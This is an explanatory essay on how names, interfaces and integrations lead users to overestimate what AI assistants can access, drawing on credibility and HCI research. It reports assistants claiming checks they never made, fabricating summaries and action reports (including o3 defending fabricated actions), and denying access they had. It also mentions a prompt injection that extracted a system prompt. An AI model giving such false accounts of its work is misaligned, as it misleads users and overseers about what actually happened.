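# How Branding, Interface Design and Product Integration Make AI Assistants Seem to Know More Than They Do

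## What an assistant can access and what it appears to access

An AI assistant is a product that uses a language model to answer questions in ordinary language and sometimes to act for its user. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are assistants, and so are many of the chat windows on bank, airline and shop websites. The company that trains the model is the developer, and the company that puts it into a product, often under its own name, is the deployer. One company can be both, as Google is with Gemini.

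Users judge what an assistant knows largely from what they can see, such as a logo, a place inside a familiar app, a list of sources, or a confident sentence beginning with "I". These features, which designers call cues, can mislead. A customer may believe that a bank's assistant can see her account, or that a chatbot can report where its training data came from. Whether such a belief is mistaken depends on how the deployer built the assistant.

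### The parts of a deployed assistant

The model at the centre of an assistant is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text until they predict well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next, and then freezes them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes what the weights hold as a lossy, biased compression of the training data. They hold nothing from after the cutoff date, when the training data ends, and ordinary conversation does not change them.

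When a user types a question, software around the model assembles a single text, called the context, from the conversation so far and whatever else the deployer has arranged to include. The model uses this text to compute a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. All the information behind a reply therefore comes from either the model's weights or the context. Companies keep much more information in databases and user profiles, but it does not affect the reply until software copies it into the context.

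The context usually opens with the system prompt, the instructions that the deployer gives the model before the user's first message. Much of an assistant's apparent self-knowledge comes from this prompt. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and they list the current Claude models and the products where they are available. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes a passage from the Claude Opus 5 prompt about how Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored them on 1 July. According to the passage, Claude knows of these events "only from this notice". Without the passage or access to search, the same model would have no information about the suspension.

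In retrieval, the software searches a document collection or the web during the conversation and adds the results to the context. According to figures Lin cites, retrieval improved GPT-4's accuracy on FreshQA, a test of questions about current facts, by 32.6 to 49.0 percent over the same model without it.

A tool is a function the assistant can call, such as a search, an account lookup or a refund. To call it, the model produces text in an agreed format. The software recognises the call, runs the function and adds the result to the context. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connected a language model to US government genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Some tools only read information, while others can also make changes. An assistant has only the tools its deployer has connected.

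Finally, the company's staff can consult logs of conversations, tool calls and errors, but the model can't unless the product feeds parts of them back to it. Some products now do this and call it memory. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), memory was on by default for the company's Free, Pro and Max plans by late August. Users often misunderstand how memory works. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), a substantial group thought that an assistant's memory ended with the chat window, and some opened new chats to "reset" it.

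Outsiders can see little of how this works. Willison has pointed out that even Anthropic's published prompts leave out the tool descriptions that the model also receives.

### Access and perceived access

Here, access means the information and systems an assistant can actually read or change during a given conversation. It is defined by conversation because the same product may reach one user's email and not another's. Privileged access is access that an outsider lacks, whether to company records, a user's account or the system's own internal states. False privileged access is a user's mistaken belief, encouraged by a product's presentation, that the assistant has privileged access. The term excludes mistaken beliefs that come only from other sources, such as a film that leads someone to think all computers are secretly connected.

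Design research has an older vocabulary for this gap. The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal. A flat, rigid surface, for example, affords standing, whether or not anyone notices. In his 1979 chapter *The Theory of Affordances*, Gibson also considered how perception goes wrong. A person walks into a closed glass door because the light reaching the eye is the same as it would be from an open doorway.

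In *Technology Affordances*, Gaver (1991) turned this into a two-by-two table for interface designers, based on whether an affordance exists and whether anything perceptible suggests it. An affordance is perceptible if both are true, and hidden if it exists but nothing suggests it. If something suggests an affordance that doesn't exist, the affordance is false, and people "may mistakenly try to act" on it. If there is neither an affordance nor a sign of one, people usually don't think of the action. False privileged access belongs with false affordances, although users may wrongly perceive knowledge as well as a possible action.

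Donald Norman, who brought Gibson's term "affordance" into design, later regretted not having written "perceived affordance" throughout. In *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, Norman (1999) argued that the designer of a screen mainly controls what people perceive to be possible, which can vary independently of what the system supports. A chat box is an extreme case because it accepts "refund my fee" as readily as "what is the capital of Peru" and returns a fluent sentence either way, whereas a greyed-out button marks a function as unavailable. The chat box itself gives almost no information about where the assistant's abilities stop, so the user has to rely on the name, the setting and the wording of the replies.

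Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT couldn't access the internet*, documented how convincingly ChatGPT appeared to read web pages. It could not open them at the time, yet people pasted in links and got back summaries. Willison invented four addresses on the technology news site Ars Technica, all concerning the singer Taylor Swift. ChatGPT declined two of them as fictional (in one, Swift was secretly a panda) and a third because its date, March 2023, was supposedly in the future. The fourth had the same plausible headline as the third but was dated 2021, and ChatGPT produced a detailed summary of the nonexistent article using only the words in the address. The refusals strengthened the illusion because they looked like the result of a check, and Willison briefly wondered whether OpenAI had added browsing. In a second test, he pasted a link to a Google document. ChatGPT responded with a request for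 a "publicly accessible link", although it could not have opened one of those either.

It is harder to say how common such assumptions are. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) defines a misconception as a belief that a tool can do something it cannot. The researchers looked for signs of such beliefs in WildChat, a public archive of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The assistant in that archive had no web access, could not run code and kept no memory between sessions. A language model flagged candidates among 11,429 conversations involving the programming language Python, and the researchers read them. They found 450 in which a request assumed an ability the assistant lacked. In 221 the user expected the assistant to read something online, in 84 to run a program, and in eight to recall an earlier session.

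That is about 4 percent of the conversations, but the figure could be too high or too low. Some users may have been testing the assistant rather than trusting it. Others will have assumed that an answer came from current documentation without typing anything that showed it. The users were also writing code, so they may not be typical of people asking about a bank charge.

### Hallucination, overreliance and anthropomorphism

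Three better-known problems overlap with false privileged access, and it is easy to run them together.

A hallucination is invented or false output that reads like fact. The summary of the Taylor Swift article was a hallucination. The belief that ChatGPT had read the article was a separate error, one that can occur even when the output is correct. In one conversation that O'Brien and colleagues describe, the user wanted code for a well-known dataset on Titanic passengers, and the assistant's code used the dataset's real column names, presumably because they appear often in training data. A user who concluded that the assistant had opened the file would have been wrong, but nothing in the answer would have revealed the mistake. When the assistant guessed the column names in an obscure weather dataset, the program crashed because those columns did not exist, and the assistant's next reply advised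 the user to check the data.

Overreliance means acting on an assistant's answer more than its accuracy warrants. In laboratory studies of Copilot, a programming assistant, participants accepted generated code without validating it. They could do this because the code looked right, even if they didn't think Copilot had inside information. But believing that an assistant has access to a source can increase overreliance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a programmer may trust an answer about a software library more if she thinks the tool has searched the official documentation.

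Anthropomorphism means crediting the system with a human-like mind. Blake Lemoine, a former Google employee, believed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, according to The Register's 2023 article *Google says it did not train its AI chatbot Bard*. Someone can believe this without assuming that the model has read anyone's files. Bank customers are probably more likely to see the assistant as a plain machine, but to assume that a machine inside the bank must be connected to the accounts. Earlier research reviewed by O'Brien and colleagues found that users of one assistant commonly expected it to use fixed rules and database lookups. Persuading people that a chatbot is "only software" will not correct that assumption, and might encourage it.

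### Four kinds of privileged access

People credit assistants with several sorts of privileged access, and each would need something different in the system to make it real.

Some of what an assistant appears to have access to concerns the company: its internal rules, records and plans, and its powers to waive a fee or rebook a flight. An assistant gets this knowledge when the deployer writes it into the system prompt or connects retrieval to internal documents, and it can take such actions only through tools. Displaying the company's name at the top of the window does not give the assistant this knowledge or the ability to take these actions.

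An assistant can use the user's own data, such as emails, balances, location and past conversations, only if the software copies it into the context or provides a tool that fetches it, usually after the user has granted permission. This applies even when the company already holds the data.

A third kind of information concerns the assistant's own workings: what the developer trained it on, which tools it has, and how it arrived at an answer. Willison (2023) observed in *Don't trust AI to talk accurately about itself* that the training data must exist before the model does. The data therefore cannot contain an account of the finished product, although asking the assistant about itself seems as natural as asking a person about their education. Accurate statements about these matters tend to come from the system prompt or a retrieved document. How well models can otherwise report on themselves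 has to be tested by experiment.

The fourth kind includes professional standing and live knowledge of the world, and it fits the definition more loosely. Professional standing is different from competence. In a 2024 trial that Lin describes, GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who used conventional resources. That ability is real, but GPT-4 has no licence, has no duty to a patient and has not examined one. Live knowledge, such as today's share price or whether a road is open, is public, but a model with frozen weights cannot access it until the deployer connects a search tool.

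### A worked example: the bank fee

Harbour, an invented bank, has an app that includes an assistant called Ask Harbour. The bank rents the model from an outside developer. The system prompt gives the assistant a name, a friendly tone and instructions to resolve questions about fees where possible. The assistant can retrieve the bank's public help pages, but Harbour has not connected any tools for looking up accounts or issuing refunds.

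A customer logs in to the app, sees a $35 overdraft fee and asks about it in the chat. The assistant replies, "I've checked your account, and the $35 fee will be refunded within five working days."

| What the customer supposes | What is in place |
|---|---|
| The assistant opened the account and found the fee | No account tool exists; the figure of $35 comes from the customer's own message |
| The chat can see what the rest of the app shows after login | The app displays the balance on the same screen, but the bank passes none of it to the model |
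| The assistant knows the refund rules and has applied them to this case | Retrieval found a public page stating that the bank may refund a first overdraft fee on request |
| Someone or something has approved the refund | No refund tool exists, and no member of staff receives a request |
| "I've checked" reports something that happened | No check took place; the model generated those words as it generated the rest |

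No one at Harbour wrote the sentence or intended to deceive. The model's context contained a bank's name, an instruction to resolve fee questions, a help page about refunds and a message from an unhappy customer. The model continued that text with what a human agent would plausibly write next. Human agents write such a sentence after looking at the account, but the model produced it without checking the account.

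The customer has good reason to believe the reply, because it carries the bank's name, appeared after she logged in with her password, and repeats the correct amount. She does not call the bank, and she does not get the $35 back. If she has already spent money because she expected it, she may be charged another fee.

Suppose Harbour connects an account lookup and a refund tool the following month. The assistant could then give the same reply to the same question, word for word, and every part of it could be true. The two versions differ only in which tools the assistant can use, and the user cannot see that difference.

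### Bard, My AI and errors in both directions

In March 2023 Google opened Bard, the forerunner of its Gemini chatbot, to people on a waiting list. When a user asked where Bard's dataset came from, the answer listed public datasets, data from third-party companies and "Google's internal data", including Google Search and Gmail. A screenshot spread on Twitter, and Lemoine maintained that the Gmail claim was true. Google denied it, first through its Workspace account and then in a statement to The Register, where a representative called the answer an example of the misleading information that language models can present confidently.

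Google had an obvious interest in denying that Bard was trained on users' email, so the supporting evidence matters. Willison turned to Google's paper on LaMDA, the model that Bard then used. According to the paper, half of the training data was dialogue from public forums, and the rest was web text, Wikipedia and programming documents. The paper cannot rule out data that Google added later for Bard. But research staff have to inspect training data, and Google tightly restricts who may look at private mail. A model trained on that mail might also reveal one person's secrets to another. The only evidence that Bard had been trained on email was its own answer. Willison explains that once the text has reached the words "Google's internal data", a list of famous Google products is a likely continuation. The alarmed readers had assumed that Bard had privileged access to its own history, and so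 inferred that it held their email as well.

A month later, another assistant made the opposite error by denying access it appeared to have. Snap was rolling out My AI, an assistant that ran on OpenAI's models, to the 750 million monthly users of its messaging app Snapchat. Kahn and Robison (2023) reported in *Snap's 'My AI' chatbot tells users it doesn't know their location* that My AI told users who asked that it had no access to their location. In screenshots that users posted, it then named the nearest McDonald's. The reporters reproduced similar exchanges.

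David An, a software developer and mathematics student, got My AI to output its system prompt through prompt injection, a message worded to override a system's hidden instructions. The prompt supplied the user's city and local time. It also contained the line "Do not mention the user's current location unless it's particularly relevant to the dialogue." Kahn and Robison wrote that Snap seemed to have told the chatbot to deny having the data. However, the quoted line only told it not to mention the location unless relevant, and the denial may have come from the model's ordinary text generation. The model could also have invented the extracted prompt, but on 26 April, Snap's *An Explainer* (2023) confirmed that My AI could use a person's location if that person already shared it with Snapchat. It also announced a change so that the assistant would make clear when it had the location and when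 it did not.

In Gaver's table, My AI's knowledge of location was a hidden affordance. Norman's *Affordances and Design* has a closer term, "perceived non-affordance", for an action that a user believes to be impossible. The bank customer was harmed by relying on a service that did not exist, whereas a Snapchat user might have left location sharing on because they believed the chatbot could not see their location. Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told the reporters that it was reasonable to expect a chatbot to explain its privacy settings, but that asking it was no substitute for reading the privacy statement.

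### How access has grown since 2023

Both episodes are in the past, and ChatGPT can now open links. In August 2024, Willison added a note to his post saying it was out of date because ChatGPT could now browse, and he changed "can't" in the title to "couldn't".

In January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, a feature that connects Gemini to a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Gemini could already retrieve information from these apps, but the new feature let it reason across them (Fortune, 2026). In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), a Google vice president, describes how Gemini found his minivan's licence plate in a photograph while he stood in line at a tyre shop. The connection is off until the user turns it on. According to Woodward, Google does not train Gemini directly on the inbox or photo library, but does train it on limited material such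 as users' prompts and Gemini's replies.

Reading a message to answer a question is different from training a model on it. A message that the software reads enters the context of one conversation, while training changes the weights used for everyone. The Bard rumour was about training, and Google said in 2026 that it still does not train directly on the inbox. Google now advertises inbox reading as a feature, though it would have sounded the same as training to most of the people who passed on the screenshot.

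Public debate has confused what an assistant can access with what it appears to access. In November 2025, Briceño (2025), a reporter at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, examined viral posts claiming that Google had given its AI access to every email in people's Gmail accounts. The Gemini research feature that prompted some of the posts needed the user's permission, but Gmail's "smart features", which use the content of messages to help write new ones, were on by default in the United States. A lawsuit in California alleges that Google also gave Gemini access to private messages by default in October 2025.

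An assistant's access now depends on the product, the subscription, the country, the date and a few settings that many people have never opened. Two people can ask the same assistant the same question about an email on the same day, both believing it can see their inbox, and only one of them will be right.

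## How people decide whether a source knows

A user who cannot see which tools an assistant has must judge what it knows from other signs. Newspaper readers and patients must do the same, since they can rarely check how a writer or doctor learned something. Psychologists study these judgments as part of source credibility, the degree to which people consider a source expert and trustworthy, apart from the content of its message.

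### Credibility and the name on the page

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) describes the classic experiment. The two Yale psychologists gave history students the same four articles on current controversies but varied the supposed author or publication named at the end of each. Some students read an article on atomic submarines attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, while others read the same article attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Beforehand, about 94 percent of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about 1 percent for *Pravda*.

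The main results come from 61 students who gave their opinions five days before the reading, straight after it and again four weeks later. The share of cases in which readers moved towards an article's position, minus the share in which they moved away, was 23.0 percent under a trusted name and 6.6 percent under a distrusted one. Students learned the facts about equally well either way, scoring 84.0 and 81.5 percent on a quiz.

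Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen to about 12 percent, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen to about 14 percent. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students still remembered the content but no longer connected it with a source they distrusted. If the same happens with assistants, a customer who doubts a chatbot's account of the refund rules may believe it a month later.

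The students rated only trustworthiness, but Oppenheimer had also led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, so the submarine result cannot separate the effect of honesty from that of expertise. *Credibility and Computing Technology* (Tseng and Fogg, 1999) defines trustworthiness and expertise as separate judgments that the perceiver makes. A trustworthy source is seen as well-intentioned, truthful and unbiased, and an expert source as knowledgeable, experienced and competent.

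A source can be expert and honest but lack the information needed to answer a particular question. A skilled, honest radiologist, for example, may not have seen a particular patient's scan. Patients seldom have to think about this, because a radiologist who has not seen the scan will normally tell them.

### Four types of computer credibility

Tseng and Fogg sort the credibility of computers into four types, according to where the belief comes from.

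Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions, such as that friends tell the truth and car salespeople may not. With an assistant, people might assume that a bank's computers hold the bank's records. Tseng and Fogg found no solid evidence that people believed computers more than human experts, although researchers had often written that the public was in awe of computers. Some studies suggested that people believed computers less than human experts.

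Reputed credibility comes from third parties, through prizes and titles for example. In one experiment, the label "specialist" alone made a piece of technology more credible. When Harbour, the invented bank with the overdraft fee, puts its name on a model rented from another company, it in effect vouches for the model.

Surface credibility is how believable a source seems on quick inspection. In laboratory tests, cool colours and a balanced layout made interfaces seem more trustworthy. An assistant can gain surface credibility by writing fluently, or by using the same fonts and colours as the page that shows the customer's account balance.

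Experienced credibility builds up through first-hand use. Suppose Ask Harbour has correctly told a customer her branch's opening hours three times. She has good evidence that it can find opening hours, which are on the public help pages, but no evidence that it can access her account. She may not distinguish between the two, since answers about either appear in the same window and in the same tone.

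Among the situations in which a computer's credibility matters, Tseng and Fogg also list reporting on work it has done, as when a spell checker reports no misspelled words. The report may be wrong about the spelling, but an ordinary program displays it only after the checking routine has run. A language model can produce "I've checked your account" when no routine has run. People who have used ordinary software for years have good reason to read a status message as a record of an event, and they may read the assistant's sentence the same way.

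### Computers as social actors

An assistant also resembles a conversation partner. In the early 1990s the communication researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues began testing whether people treat computers as they treat one another, an idea they called "computers are social actors", or CASA. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) reported that very slight cues could lead people to behave socially towards computers. When judging computers, participants who knew them well followed the human rule that praise from others is worth more than self-praise. They also treated different voices as different speakers.

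The best-known CASA experiment, published in 1994, concerned politeness. People tend to judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks than when a third party does. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the design. A desktop computer presented each student with 20 facts about American culture, set a 12-question test, marked it, and praised its own teaching. The student then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room. The program used no faces or voices and never called itself "I". With ten students in each group, ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other one, as if students were being polite to the computer that had taught them.

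In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) concluded from such experiments that people respond to media as they do to real life. They argued that everyone does this and that "thinking will not make it go away". Their explanation was that the human brain evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially, so it has no separate way of reacting to a machine that does.

In an early review of *The Media Equation*, Paul Dourish pointed out that sociologists had long criticised this kind of laboratory study because social action unfolds in everyday interaction. Tourangeau (2001) tested the theory in web surveys rather than the laboratory, varying features such as the amount of personal feedback, and found little support for it.

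In 2022 Heyselaar repeated the 1994 politeness experiment with 132 participants in the Netherlands, using the original scripts. Ratings averaged 5.7 on both the same machine and the other one. A study of that size could have missed a small effect, but the original effect was large.

To explain the failed replication, Heyselaar proposes that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. Several other results fit this explanation, including a 2021 study of robots that found no social effect. But the replication did not test novelty directly, because it used one familiar machine and no unfamiliar one. Tourangeau's negative result also fits poorly, because web surveys were still fairly new at the time. Heyselaar also mentions that the replication may have failed because participants used to cloud services mistakenly assumed that the first computer could access what they typed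 into the second, and so were polite on both.

The evidence on whether people respond socially to assistants is mixed. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will respond socially to chatbots because they are still new and give more social cues than a desktop computer. If Heyselaar is right about novelty, the response should fade as chatbots become ordinary. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that the original experiments typically used single sessions with machines that followed fixed rules, whereas current assistants adapt to users and keep information about them. In any case, being polite to a chatbot is different from believing that it knows something. A person can thank a chatbot without supposing that it has read their file, or be curt with it while supposing that it has.

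### Whom users take the source to be

In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) concluded that people who respond socially to a computer treat the computer itself as the source, rather than the people behind it. In their first experiment, all participants had an identical interaction with a computer, but the researchers told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently. The groups also differed in a second experiment, which replaced the programmer with a "networker", an imagined person in another room. If people normally had a programmer or a hidden person in mind, being told so should not have changed their responses.

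Earlier research found that people who look things up with search engines become overconfident in their own knowledge, as if they had known the answers all along. In the two experiments of *Mind or Machine?*, people who got their information from a conversational agent did not show this overconfidence, and a more humanlike agent may even have lowered their confidence. People appear to see information from a conversation as belonging to someone or something else.

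Neither pair of experiments offered a company as the possible source, which is the case that matters most for a branded assistant. A Harbour customer might think she is dealing with the bank, in which case she will expect the assistant to know whatever the bank knows. Or she might think Ask Harbour is a separate being that works there, and she will then expect it to have an employee's access to the bank's systems. Few customers will think of the outside developer that trained the model, or of the staff member who wrote the system prompt and left out the account tool.

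### Cues that trigger rules of thumb

*The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) explains credibility judgments without assuming that people treat machines as persons. A feature of the technology provides a cue, which triggers a heuristic (a rule of thumb stored in memory), and the user relies on that heuristic to judge credibility, often without noticing. MAIN stands for four groups of features: modality, such as text or video; agency, meaning who or what appears to be the source; interactivity; and navigability. Users apply a heuristic only if the cue is available when they decide, the rule comes readily to mind, and it seems relevant to the question.

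One of Sundar's rules is the machine heuristic. In an experiment with Nass, participants read identical online news stories and were told that news editors, other users, the computer or they themselves had selected them. They rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer had chosen them than when they thought editors had, and they liked the stories even more when they thought other users had. Sundar attributes the computer's advantage over editors to people's assumption that a machine selects objectively and without ideological bias. The experiment concerned only the choice of news stories, and a machine can be impartial and wrong, so the result doesn't establish the broader rule often drawn from it in later discussion, that machines are accurate.

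Other rules in the model apply to assistants more directly. An official source triggers the authority heuristic, and software that seems meant to help triggers the helper heuristic. Replies that depend on what the user said earlier, as Ask Harbour's did when it repeated the customer's own figure, suggest relevance and reliability. Rules can also compete. A human face or name on the interface weakens the machine heuristic and strengthens the sense of a social presence, so the same assistant may seem less objective and more caring. Sundar presents many of these rules as hypotheses about young people's use of the web and does not test them one by one in the chapter.

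### The argument from cues to access

Put together, this research suggests a short argument for expecting false privileged access to be common:

1. People judge what a source knows largely by cues.
2. Among humans, the cues usually go with access. A clerk behind a bank counter can see the accounts.
3. A deployer can supply the cue without the access.
4. So users will overestimate what assistants can access.

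The claim that people judge by cues has wide support. In a survey of more than 2,500 people that Sundar describes, nearly half the comments on the credibility of websites mentioned how the site looked. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) had participants assess comments containing logical fallacies. They spent less time on comments labelled as written by a human, or by a human with AI, and were more easily fooled by them. Those who saw no label were somewhat less confident in their judgments. Text chat probably makes people depend more on cues because it removes faces and tone of voice, and *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) notes that people then rely more on wording and style. But a cue has no effect unless people notice it. Fogg holds in *Prominence-Interpretation Theory* that users must first notice an element of a website and then interpret it, and two people may interpret the same logo differently.

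No experiment cited here measures how often human cues go with access, but everyday institutions give good reason to think they do. A bank has normally hired and trained the person behind its counter and given them a login. Sundar describes heuristics as generalisations from experience, and customers have had much experience with clerks. Some staff do lack access, such as a trainee on their first morning or a call-centre worker who cannot open another department's files, but this does little harm because they usually know it and tell the customer. The assistant in the Harbour example had a clerk's position and manner but did not detect that it lacked access.

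A deployer can clearly give an assistant cues that suggest knowledge without giving it access to the information. A bank can give its assistant a name and a friendly manner with a few lines of a system prompt, but account lookups require a connection to the bank's systems and rules about who may use that connection. It is still unclear how often deployers provide the cues without the access, and the proportion will change as more of them connect real tools.

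The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that users apply to assistants what they have learned from clerks. CASA research once seemed to guarantee this, but the failed replication has made it less certain. Even a customer who doesn't think of the assistant as a person can wrongly believe that it can see her account. If she regards it as part of the bank's computer system, she may assume that it is connected to everything else in that system, just as Heyselaar's participants may have assumed that two computers shared data.

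The argument supports a narrower prediction, that users will overestimate what an assistant can access when the product shows signs of a connection it lacks, and may underestimate it when the product has a connection but shows no sign of one. Even when cues are present, they raise only some beliefs. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that users who were shown three functions of an assistant instead of one thought it more versatile, but not reliably more intelligent or trustworthy. Users also underestimate access, as some Snapchat users may have done when My AI denied having their location. Lin describes misconceptions in both directions: some users think a model learns from every chat and remembers them, and others think it remembers nothing.

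### Whether experience corrects the mistake

One objection is that people learn from experience. A customer whose refund never arrives will trust the next promise less, and after a few such episodes she will no longer believe a promise because it carries the bank's name. Some evidence supports this. Tseng and Fogg report that computers lose credibility when users notice their errors, and that even small errors reduce it disproportionately. O'Brien and colleagues review laboratory research in which first-time users of the programming assistant Copilot over-relied on it more often than experienced users did.

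Users can learn this way only if they find out that something went wrong. They notice quickly when a program is broken, but often get no sign that they are mistaken about what the assistant can access, as with the Titanic code. O'Brien and colleagues also examined how the assistant replied when a request assumed an ability it lacked. It refused outright in only a minority of the conversations. In others it qualified its answer or produced text as though it had done what the user asked. Among the most common misconceptions, it refused least often where a result was easiest to fabricate, which is also where users would find the fabrication hardest to spot.

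Those conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and newer assistants with real tools can do more of what earlier ones only claimed to do. But O'Brien and colleagues quote a later technical report on OpenAI's o3, which found that the model "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" and defended the fabrications when users challenged them.

Users who notice an error may still misjudge what caused it. The Harbour customer might decide that the bank broke its word or that the assistant is careless, and still believe that the assistant looked at her account. Visible errors also don't always put people off. In one study that Tseng and Fogg cite, drivers did not dismiss a car navigation system despite error rates as high as 30 percent. People are also readier to accept a computer's information when they know little about the subject or have already failed to solve the problem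 alone, as is true of many people who use a bank's chat window.

Experience is therefore likely to correct people's beliefs about functions they use often and can check at once, such as opening a link. It will do much less to correct their beliefs about whether an assistant can answer a question they ask once a year, such as one about a bank fee, especially if the bank has changed the assistant's tools in the meantime.

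## Names, brands and professional titles

Harbour, the invented bank, calls its assistant Ask Harbour, but it could have chosen "Maya, your Harbour mortgage adviser". The longer name combines a personal name, a brand and a professional title. People often treat these cues as one, but each suggests a different kind of access.

"Harbour" is the company's brand, so it suggests access to whatever the company holds, including its internal rules and the customer's account, and perhaps the power to change them. "Maya" is a personal name, which usually comes with a character who has a friendly manner and a picture and says "I". A customer who thinks of the assistant as a person may expect it to remember last week's conversation and to know how it reached an answer. "Mortgage adviser" suggests expertise, training and professional standing. Some titles also suggest access to the information that goes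 with the job. People expect a therapist to have notes from the last session and a nurse to have read the chart.

Researchers have run experiments on all three cues, although they have measured trust far more often than beliefs about access.

### Specialist labels, from televisions to chatbots

The oldest of these experiments, published by Nass, Reeves and Leshner in 1996 as *Technology and Roles*, used television sets. According to Paul Dourish's review of Reeves and Nass, some people watched news and entertainment segments on a set labelled a "news and entertainment television", while others watched the news on a "news television" and the entertainment on an "entertainment television". The second group rated the same news as more informative and objective, and the same entertainment as more relaxing and enjoyable.

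A television shows whatever signal reaches it, so the sign gave no information about the quality of the programme. In a 1992 release, the Stanford University News Service said viewers were applying a rule they use for people, that a jack of all trades is master of none. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviewed related experiments, including some in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers. A simpler explanation may be that a sign reading "news television" leads viewers to expect serious news and therefore to find it, without treating the set as a person.

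In *Effects of specialization in computers, web sites, and web agents*, Koh and Sundar (2010) asked 124 people to buy wine from a specially built site. The web agent (an automated helper), the site and the computer could each be a wine specialist or a generalist, which made eight combinations. Specialisation affected trust and the time people took to decide, and the effect of specialising any one of the three depended on the other two. In another wine-shopping experiment, with 140 people, Koh and Sundar (2010), in *Heuristic versus systematic processing of specialist versus generalist sources in online media*, found that labelling the agent a specialist raised trust in the website and the product descriptions as well as in the agent.

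Researchers went on to study specialist labels on smartphones and voice assistants, according to *Exploring the effects of specialist versus generalist embodied virtual agents*. A much larger experiment on chatbots built on language models found no advantage for the label. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 US adults three conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice about eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, going to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and freezing one's eggs to have children later. A third of the participants saw advice from a registered nurse answering through a patient portal, another third saw advice from an "AI nurse" custom-trained on medical data, and the rest saw advice from ChatGPT, which the researchers described as a general tool not built for clinical use.

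Participants rated the AI nurse about as competent as ChatGPT, at 4.82 and 4.88 on a seven-point scale. The human nurse averaged 5.6, which was 0.58 standard deviations above the AI nurse, a medium-sized gap. Ratings of the advice itself, out of five, were 3.13 for the AI nurse, 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.53 for the human. Inattention cannot explain the similar ratings of the two AIs, because the researchers removed anyone who failed to identify the source. The sample was also large enough, since the published means and standard deviations imply a margin of error of about 0.17 points on the competence scale. The specialist label therefore probably added no more than a tenth of a point.

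The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Participants rated advice that matched common sense at 3.46 and accurate but surprising advice at 3.12, and the gap was wider for chest pain than for diet.

Landrum and colleagues offer several explanations for finding no label effect. Each participant saw only one source and so had nothing to compare it with. People may already think of general-purpose AI as competent in health. And ChatGPT is familiar, whereas the AI nurse was unknown. The last explanation is the strongest reason not to conclude that titles do nothing, because the experiment compared a famous, untitled brand with an unknown product that had a professional title. The product's unfamiliarity may have offset any benefit from the title. A cleaner test would use the same brand for both versions, for example by comparing ChatGPT with ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI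 has since announced.

The label did seem to matter to some people. Participants who were more sceptical of medicine, who agreed, for example, that home remedies often beat a doctor's prescriptions, tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18). Ratings of ChatGPT showed no such pattern (−0.04). The correlation is small and comes from an exploratory analysis, but earlier research links this kind of scepticism to putting off visits to the doctor. The people most swayed by a medical title may therefore be the least likely to check the advice with a clinician.

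A nurse who answers through a patient portal can usually open the patient's record. Some participants may have rated the human nurse highly because they assumed she had seen the chart, rather than because she was human or licensed. Landrum and colleagues did not ask participants whether they had assumed this.

### Personal names, pictures and companions

In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 screenshots from 53 existing programs and apps that had added generative AI. A few of the assistants had personal names, such as Aria in the Opera browser and Leo in Brave. Many more were named after a working relationship or a job, such as Microsoft's Copilot, Zoom's Companion, the Analyst in Google Chat and the Cocreator in Paint. Snapchat and Messages displayed the assistant as a contact, in the same kind of conversation window people use with friends.

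The most common picture was a spark, often with a mauve gradient, which the researchers connect with magic. Most icons show roughly what a button does, as scissors do for "cut", but a spark shows only that the function is special. Beignon and colleagues argue that magical imagery lets a company present AI as an all-purpose tool without stating what it does not do. In one of their examples, the search engine Qwant called its AI answer a "flash" response, though it appeared well after the ordinary results. Users could see that delay, but they have no comparable way to see whether an "Analyst" has read the company's files.

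The collection shows what companies do but not how users react. The researchers gathered examples from their own software, from acquaintances and from followers on the social network Mastodon. They gave no counts because the sample was not representative. Their main concern was the environmental harm of pushing people towards AI.

The best evidence for effects on belief comes from experiments that vary how AI in general is described. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos of under five minutes with the same narrator and similar graphics. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third presented them as potential companions with intentions of their own. In November 2024, 470 US adults watched one of the videos or none, then rated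 from one to seven how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

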